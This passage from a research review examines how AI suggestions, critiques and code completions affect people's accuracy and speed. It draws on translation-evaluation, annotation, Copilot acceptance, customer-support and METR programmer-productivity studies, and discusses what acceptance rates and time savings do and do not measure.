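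Trębacz and colleagues chose to show fewer comments with higher precision, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. With that setting, programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of the comments. Like other acceptance rates, this does not measure precision. For automated checks used during training, they prefer to accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

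Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, deliberately showed people too many possible errors. Professional translators scored short German translations, some of which GPT-4 had already marked for errors. The researchers reasoned that translators can delete a false mark faster than they can scan for a missing one. The formula supports this if marks are quick to check. If each mark takes five seconds to check and precision is 30%, the marks are worthwhile as long as finding a real error is worth at least about 17 seconds.

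| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but this exaggerates the gain because GPT-4 supplied most of the marks. Time per passage fell by only a tenth. Some of the additional marks may identify errors that unaided translators missed, and others may be false marks that nobody deleted. Translators agreed with one another more when they had AI marks, but this isn't evidence for either explanation, since they all started from the same AI marks.

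Zouhar and colleagues also garbled some translations without marking the damage. In one, the end of a sentence about postponing a meeting became "squirrels are never". Translators who saw AI marks elsewhere in the text marked 71% of the garbled words, compared with 56% for those who saw none. But they scored the garbled version lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unaided translators. The unaided translators may have noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it.

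These visible failures made translators more cautious. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a garbled one and 73% in the document just after it.

### Do raters reach better verdicts?

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily improve a rater's feedback. Raters often have to choose the better of two answers, and a newly found flaw matters only if it changes their choice. Finding a flaw that both answers share makes no difference.

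Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques for such comparisons, measuring accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people significantly improved raters' accuracy, but any improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. Raters did become faster. Saunders and colleagues then turned to finding flaws, where they expected an effect to be easier to measure.

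McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Model-written critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the decisive bugs. They had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get working solutions to problems this hard, but generated only one critique of each solution.

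A third test covered answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT found a problem in one of them, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

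The critiques probably revealed flaws that the first rater had missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and these may have been worse than the average "flawless" answer. There were also no reference ratings to check whether the reviewers were right to agree. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewers judged the problems raised in the critique to be false or minor.

### Evidence, reasoning or a verdict

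A critic can also show raters its reasoning, its verdict or the evidence behind its objections. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, search results significantly helped raters only when shown with selected quotations, so the AI may have helped most by picking out the relevant passages.

Wrong verdicts significantly lowered raters' accuracy only when they came with a confidence score or the AI's reasoning, even though raters were warned that the assistant could make mistakes. Offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy didn't stop raters from relying too much on verdicts with reasoning. Every form of help made raters slower, and they took longest with search results alone.

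With practice, raters' unaided accuracy on the sentences where the AI was least confident rose from 67.3% (69.3% in one of the paper's figures) to 74.1%. Seeing the AI's full output then lowered their accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%.

Explanations helped more on the law school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. People who saw only a model's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. The explanation raised accuracy from 62.5% to 89.2% when the model was right, and from 27.5% to 47.5% when it was wrong.

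These figures imply that the model was right on 60% of the questions, almost the same as Jain and colleagues' AI on its least confident sentences (60.5%), so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain why reasoning helped in one experiment and not in the other. One possible reason is that an admission test question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, while a rater who reads an argument about an outside fact still has to find out whether the fact is true.

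In another fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones together with its prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. The last round of the DeepMind experiments had a similar result. Sending only the doubtful sentences to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 90.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it only to 90.5%.

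## Records from annotation projects and tools in daily use

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours. People who build datasets or write software may use suggestions for months, and their tools record which ones they kept and how long the work took.

### What a finished dataset reveals

Pharmacogenomics is the study of how genes affect people's responses to drugs. *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* (Legrand, Gogdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 945 sentences in which annotators labeled drugs, genes, diseases and related terms. Software marked some of the terms first. Two annotators then separately corrected the labels in each sentence, a third revised their work, and two experts made the labels consistent across the dataset.

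The table compares the software's marks with the final labels.

| What counts as a match | Precision of the software's marks | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, whatever the type of term | 94.1% | 64.0% |
| Any overlap, same type of term | 79.6% | 54.1% |
| Same start and end, whatever the type | 72.9% | 49.6% |
| Same start, end and type | 66.9% | 45.5% |

The marks nearly always pointed to something that needed a label, but people changed or removed a third of them. The acceptance rate is therefore about 94% if edited marks count as accepted, and 67% if they don't. People also had to find more than a third of the final terms themselves.

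These figures probably overstate how well the software performed. The project used only sentences in which the software had found at least one drug and one genetic factor, so annotators never saw sentences where it had missed everything. The annotators also discarded about half of the 1,897 sentences they were given, mostly for being about other subjects, such as gene therapy. The software's scores may also be inflated, as the parsers' were, because people made the final labels by correcting its marks.

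Legrand and colleagues didn't compare annotators with and without the marks. Their records show how much people had to correct, but not whether correcting was faster than starting from scratch.

### Practice can look like help

Cejuela, McQuilton and colleagues (2014), in *tagtog*, timed two curators marking gene names in research articles. Each curator first marked 20 articles by hand. The tagtog tool learned from these labels and pre-annotated another 20, which the curator corrected.

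| Curator | 20 articles by hand | 20 pre-annotated articles | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in this kind of annotation | 6 h 34 min | 4 h 5 min | 38% |
| Not an expert | 9 h 19 min | 4 h 49 min | 48% |

Both curators had practiced for hours before they saw any suggestions. The non-expert had more to learn, which could explain why that curator saved more time. Cejuela and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the tool may account for some of the gain. The second set of articles may also have been easier. The paper doesn't report whether the labels the curators corrected were as accurate as the ones they made by hand.

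A German project that labeled political claims in newspaper articles about migration shows how large the effect of practice can be. Six experienced annotators, split into two groups, worked through four rounds of ten articles. In each round, only one group had a model's suggestions. The project estimated that suggestions saved about 42 seconds per article, while each round of practice saved about 30. If everyone had worked one round without suggestions and then one round with them, as in the tagtog test, the suggestions would have appeared to save 72 seconds per article.

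Even the 42-second saving could be due to chance. The time saved was statistically significant in a simple analysis, but not once the researchers controlled for differences between the annotators. The estimate barely changed (from 39 seconds to 43, or 42 after also accounting for practice) but became much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about 106 seconds to a loss of about 21. Two annotators became much faster with suggestions, two hardly changed and two became slightly slower. Six people are too few to show whether suggestions usually save time.

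The effect on quality was more consistent. All six annotators found more of the claims when they had suggestions. Their average recall rose from 74% to 80%, and their precision hardly changed. However, the model's suggestions had been among the candidates for the gold standard, which may have raised the assisted scores.

### Time saved in one step and lost in another

Hospitals have to remove names, dates and other identifying details from medical records before researchers can share them. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes 2,100 Australian pathology reports in which such details were labeled to help developers build software that removes them. Two annotators worked on the reports in three sets of 700, using a different method for each set.

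| Method | First annotator | Second annotator | Working together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotates, second reviews | 24.65 hours | 4.5 hours | 8.25 hours | 37.4 hours |
| Both annotate separately | 25.9 hours | 19.55 hours | 9.75 hours | 55.2 hours |
| Software pre-annotates, first corrects, second reviews | 10.8 hours | 7.2 hours | 9.75 hours | 27.75 hours |

Pre-annotation took half as long as having both people annotate separately, but separate annotation requires each person to do the whole job. The first row is a closer comparison because the annotators had the same roles, and pre-annotation took 26% less time than that.

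The first annotator saved nearly 14 hours with pre-annotation. But the second annotator spent 2.7 hours longer on review, and the two spent 1.5 hours longer working together. These later steps used up about 30% of the time saved in the first. Anyone who timed only the first annotator would have concluded that pre-annotation cut the work by more than half. The totals exclude the time needed to adapt the software to Australian records, which Jonnagaddala and colleagues assumed was small.

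The paper concluded that pre-annotation was less reliable than having one person annotate and another review, and recommended the latter. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The agreement scores of 0.87 and 0.90 for the pre-annotated reports measure how well the software agreed with each annotator, while the scores of 0.96 and 0.93 for the other two methods measure how well the annotators agreed with each other.

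A more comparable score measures how closely the annotators' labels matched the final ones. It averaged 0.978 when one person annotated and the other reviewed, 0.971 with pre-annotation, and 0.966 when both annotated separately. These differences are small. The final labels also came from the same two people, so the scores don't account for errors that both missed.

### Old labels as new suggestions

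Some tools base their suggestions on labels that people have already given. *SemClinBr* (Oliveira, Peters and colleagues, 2022) describes a 14-month project that labeled 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes with the help of such a tool, which suggested labels from earlier notes and from a medical vocabulary.

Oliveira and colleagues analyzed the errors and found that the tool had helped spread inconsistencies through the dataset. Annotators had come to trust it so much that they sometimes accepted its suggestions without checking. Changes to the project's guidelines made the problem worse, because the tool could still suggest labels that people had given under the old rules.

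The paper doesn't report how many labels were affected, and its error analysis probably missed some. Two people labeled each note, but the analysis covered only passages from documents where their agreement was low. If both accepted the same wrong suggestion, their agreement made the error less likely to be examined. A project with a tool like this could recheck its stored labels whenever the rules change, so that annotators don't keep seeing outdated ones.

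### How often programmers accept suggested code

Code completion tools display a suggestion in gray text after the cursor. The programmer can press a key to insert it or keep typing to ignore it. GitHub's *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* reports that users of its Copilot tool accepted 27% of the completions they saw in early 2022. It cites a rate of 10% for an earlier tool, IntelliCode Compose.

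More recent figures are close to Copilot's. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites an acceptance rate of about one third for Copilot in daily work at the company ZoomInfo. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report that users of JetBrains code editors pressed tab to accept 31% of the completions they saw.

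These rates are lower than most in the labeling experiments, where people accepted between 45% and 73% of suggestions. An annotator has to label every item, and a correct suggestion is usually the label they want. A programmer can reject good code because they were about to write something else, or never read it because they were already typing.

The acceptance rate also depends on which completions the tool displays. In JetBrains editors, users see only 31% of the completions the model generates, partly because many no longer fit by the time they are ready. If users accept 31% of the completions they see, they accept about one in ten of all those generated.

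De Moor and colleagues tested a filter that hides completions the user seems unlikely to accept, giving it to a randomly chosen group of users. With the filter, the acceptance rate rose by between 33% and 48%, depending on the programming language. (These are relative increases, so a 40% increase would take a rate from 31% to about 43%.) But the share of users' code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14%. This fall was not statistically significant, though there was no sign that people got more code from the tool.

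Filtering completions can raise a programmer's acceptance rate while reducing the number they accept. Suppose a programmer sees 100 completions and accepts 31. A filter then hides 40 of them, including four that the programmer would have accepted. The programmer now accepts 27 out of 60, so the acceptance rate rises from 31% to 45%. The filter may still be worthwhile if it spares them many interruptions, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure that benefit.

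Acceptance also depends on people's habits. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions tended to be accepted more often by programmers and in projects with higher past acceptance rates. A company that compares two tools by acceptance rate should therefore assign programmers to them at random. Otherwise, the tool with the higher rate may have users who would accept more suggestions from any tool.

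### Acceptance and the feeling of being productive

GitHub's researchers wanted to know which usage figures best reflected how productive people felt. They emailed 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage logs. Respondents rated how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot".

The acceptance rate predicted people's answers better than any other measure tested, but the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounted for about 6% of the variation. The researchers also measured how much accepted code was still unchanged after periods of 30 seconds to 10 minutes. This was a weaker predictor than acceptance, although they had expected it to matter because code that people accept and then delete wastes their time twice.

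One possible explanation is that people notice when a tool writes a line for them more easily than they notice the time they lose to it. A programmer may lose a second to each of dozens of rejected completions, or spend ten minutes the next day on a bug in code they accepted. De Moor and colleagues note that programmers often accept code and put off checking it. Another possible explanation is that people who like the tool both accept more suggestions and rate it higher, without either causing the other.

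The survey didn't measure how much work people finished, so it can't show whether those who accepted more suggestions were more productive. The GitHub paper cites an experiment with 25 programmers that found no significant correlation between their survey answers and the time they took to complete tasks. That experiment was too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but it doesn't support using survey answers instead of measured times.

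### Suggested replies in customer support

Customer support has better records of output because companies log how many problems each worker resolves. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. Some workers got the assistant months before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

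Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled workers. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) notes that other studies of generative AI also tend to find larger gains for less experienced workers.

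Workers followed about 38% of the suggestions, including cases where they typed a reply themselves that closely resembled the suggestion. A tool can therefore raise output even when people reject most of what it suggests. Workers who followed more suggestions gained more, but they chose how many to follow, so other differences between them may explain the larger gains.

During unexpected outages of the assistant, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They couldn't have been copying its suggestions then, so they had probably learned from earlier ones. They may have learned partly from suggestions they read but didn't use.

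This is more encouraging than most of the annotation evidence, but support workers can often tell from the customer's reply whether a suggestion was good, and annotators seldom get such feedback.

### When programmers felt faster but were slower

Becker and colleagues, at the AI evaluation organization METR, compared how much time programmers thought AI had saved with how much it actually saved. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, which took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

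The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they believed that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off than the programmers, predicting savings of 38–39%.

The programmers' predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't generally poor at estimating time. But no programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare their impressions with. They could work without AI whenever they thought it would slow them down, and their optimism may have led them to use it too often.

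The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code that Cursor generated. This figure isn't directly comparable with the rates for code completion, because Cursor can also rewrite whole sections of a program on request. At an acceptance rate of 44%, the tool saves time only if the average accepted output saves at least 1.3 times as much time as the average rejected output wastes. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code by hand.

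All of the programmers also said they needed to modify the AI-generated code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

The slowdown seemed larger on tasks the programmers knew well. Similarly, Fort and Sagot's more accurate annotator had gained least from pre-annotated words. The programmers knew details of their projects that the AI lacked, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay. On unfamiliar work, some found AI very helpful. One estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using a particular feature.

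Speed may not be the only reason people like these tools. After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, and some said working with AI took less effort. Work that feels easier may also seem faster, or people may be willing to take a little longer if the work is less tiring.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect on speed. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues asked 96 engineers to complete a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. The researchers set this task, whereas METR's programmers chose work on projects they had known for years. METR's programmers therefore needed less help, which may explain some of the difference.

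### Newer tools, and people who won't work without them

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, which are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole programming task. The results, reported in February 2026 (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

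| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but METR believes the true time savings were probably larger than estimated. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to accept the restriction.

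Those who did take part left out some of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had left out tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If they submit only the first nine, the trial shows no time saved. Across all ten, AI reduces the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20.

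Some programmers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks would make unaided work look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR calls the results only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup and is changing its study design.

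But the 47% in the example may overstate the practical benefit. Without AI, the programmer might have decided that the 20-hour task wasn't worth doing and done something more useful instead. Some participants told METR that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, so the time saved on a task may not equal the value gained.

Another approach is to measure how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can lead people to write longer code that does the same thing, so the number of lines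 can rise without any gain in useful work.

To measure work rather than lines of code, the research group Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced programmer without AI would need to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models estimated that on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. No group did the work without AI for comparison, so the estimates depend on how well the models judge human working time. But nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so if the estimates are even roughly right, AI greatly increased what these people produced on those days.
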